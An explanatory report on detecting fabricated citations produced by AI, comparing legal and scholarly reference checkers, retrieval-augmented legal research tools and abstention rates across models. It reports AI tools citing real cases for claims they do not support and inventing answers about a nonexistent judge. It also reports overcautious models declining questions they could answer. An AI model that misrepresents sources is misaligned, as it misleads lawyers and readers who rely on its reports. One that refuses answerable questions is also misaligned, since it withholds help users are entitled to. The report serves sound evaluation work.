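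Each of the eight invented citations examined in *Mata v. Avianca* gives a volume and page that belong to a real case, so a check that accepts any page within a case would pass all eight. Some databases recognise only a case's first page. When Liu and colleagues had an AI agent look up page 608 of a reporter volume on CourtListener, it found nothing, although that page belongs to a decision that starts on page 599. An index of this kind should find only two of the eight citations, and both lead to the wrong case. Comparing the party names catches all eight with either kind of index. UNC Law Library reports that the commercial databases Lexis and Westlaw occasionally linked an invented case to the real one at the same citation.

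Checkers for scholarly references also rely mainly on comparing each reference with real papers. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 94 of the 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS 2025, mostly because the listed authors did not match any real paper with a similar title. The six it missed each resembled a single real paper in both title and authors. The test included no genuine references, so it did not measure how often the tool flags those by mistake.

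### Real items that the database lacks

False alarms depend on the share of real items that the database leaves out. The npm registry is complete by definition, because a package that it doesn't list can't be installed from it. No index covers all scholarly publications. CourtListener could not resolve about 10% of the real citations in Liu and colleagues' data, so a program that treated every failed lookup as a fabrication would wrongly flag those citations.

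Canada has less of this problem. Its free database CanLII covers nearly all decisions since 2001. According to a Canadian ruling that Liu and colleagues quote, checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) compared five free checkers on 104 scholarly references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems in the other 33, including wrong authors and incorrect DOIs as well as invented references.

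| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

HalRef flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the real ones, so its flags did not help distinguish the two in this test. Its developer built it for papers that use one computational linguistics association's layout, which may explain the result. Badalova and Mayr also blame errors in extracting references from PDFs and gaps in the databases. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document, so the ranking of the tools is less reliable than the finding that false alarms were common.

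*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports a larger test on 2,526 references, more than half of them faulty. A program that checked only whether each DOI worked caught 21.8% of the faulty ones. Made-up DOIs almost always lead nowhere, but many faulty references had a real DOI or none at all.

A language model caught more faulty references when it had access to databases, but it also raised more false alarms. With a lookup tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99% of the faulty references but also flagged 43.1% of the real ones, up from 12.7% when it judged them from memory. Kim and colleagues found that models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. They recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or if a record contradicts it.

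They also tested a two-stage design in which a rule-based program checks every reference and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, it caught 99.0% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. The team developed the rule-based program alongside the test, so these figures are a best case. Even at those rates, only about 35% of its flags would be correct in a collection where 2% of references are faulty. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best independent model, about 16% would be correct. An editor could use either system's flags to decide which references to check, but they aren't reliable enough to justify accusing an author.

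### Checking citations in court briefs

Liu and colleagues built a similar test for law. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 summaries of court decisions written by language models. Their agents could search CourtListener and the web. The table shows the share of each kind of error that two of the agents found.

| Error | What a checker needs | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
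|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | A list of citations | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong case name for the citation | The name recorded there | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong page within the case | The opinion with its page numbers | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | The text of the opinion | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | Someone or something to read and interpret it | 83.2% | 60.3% |

The first row makes fabrications look easier to catch than they are, because the researchers used citations to made-up reporters, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", which no database would contain. The invented cases in *Mata* had real reporters and mostly plausible page numbers, so the second row is the better guide to catching them. Wrong pages were hard to find partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers.

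GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct, even though more than half the texts contained an error. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found 62.8% of the errors when running Opus 4.8, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Of 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener search did not find, Gemini flagged 65.9%, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 from other sources, such as a later court filing that quoted the same citation.

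The Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, offers a free tool called Citation Lookup. Hicks explains that it shows whether a case exists and where to read it, but not whether the case supports the argument. Checking whether a later court overturned the case requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions, and the project is still building a free one.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

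Legal research companies try to prevent fabrication with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from them. LexisNexis advertised that its product delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations."

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this promise with 202 legal questions that they had publicly registered before the evaluation. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or "misgrounded" (citing a source that did not support it), and as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct statement without a citation.

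| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 18% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database. The versions tested date from spring 2024 and have since been updated, so the kinds of error they made are more useful than the rates. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real opinion by another judge.

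Both citations would pass an existence check. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would pass too. They consider errors that cite real sources potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader must open and understand the source to notice the error.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight experimental systems on 317 questions about the GDPR and a French-language civil code. Each system paired one of two search methods with one of four models. Depending on the system and the law, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. Most of the faulty answers had just one such claim among sound ones.

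The lowest figure, 8.3%, may be too low. It is the share of answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim when GPT-5 used keyword search on the civil code. A separate count of contradicted claims alone gave 16.6%. The first count should already include those claims, so the two counts must have used different comparisons.

Questions with a false premise were particularly difficult. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. On another set of GDPR questions, written by a legal expert, all six systems gave faulty answers more often to false-premise questions than to general ones. Retrieval can find the relevant articles, but the model must still detect that none of them contains the supposed rule.

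Retrieval changes the kind of error because it gives the model real names and citations to copy but does little to limit what the model writes about them. *Robers* has one citation, which a database can confirm, but a model can misstate its ruling in countless plausible ways, and no registry lists the correct summaries. HalluHard found the same shift for GPT-5.2-thinking, where search removed most of the bad references but hardly any of the unsupported claims that cited real sources.

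### The cost of declining to answer

Abstention needs no database, so it can prevent fabrications that no lookup would catch, such as a private person's birthday. But a model that abstains can also withhold correct answers, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends reporting both the share of questions a model answers and the share of those answers that are wrong.

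A single hallucination rate can hide whether a model is declining questions it would probably get wrong or simply answering fewer questions. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, then starts declining half of all questions at random, leaving 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Wrong answers have fallen from 40% to 20% of all questions, but 40% of the answers users receive are still wrong.

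The table below compares two leading models on both numbers, using figures calculated from Artificial Analysis's published scores for autumn 2026. The last column excludes partial answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partial | Wrong when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Fable gives about 94 more right answers than Gemini per 1,000 questions, and 174 more wrong ones. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is clearly true of court filings, where one invented case can lead to a fine. Someone collecting ideas to check later might prefer Fable.

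Other models decline even more, with GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declining about half the questions in *KGHaluBench*. Some of this caution is misplaced. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that instructions to abstain eliminated hallucinations from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in a small test, but also made both models decline 10% of the questions they could have answered. Ask Practical Law AI did much worse, giving incomplete answers to 62% of Magesh and colleagues' questions and hallucinating in nearly half of its remaining answers.

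*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Unlike abstention, a lookup can replace a wrong detail with the right one, as clibib did for many reference fields. But a program that deletes whatever it can't find can lose correct details, as an overcautious model does. It would delete almost no real npm packages, because the registry is complete. If it checked American court decisions only against CourtListener's citation index, it would delete roughly one genuine citation in ten.
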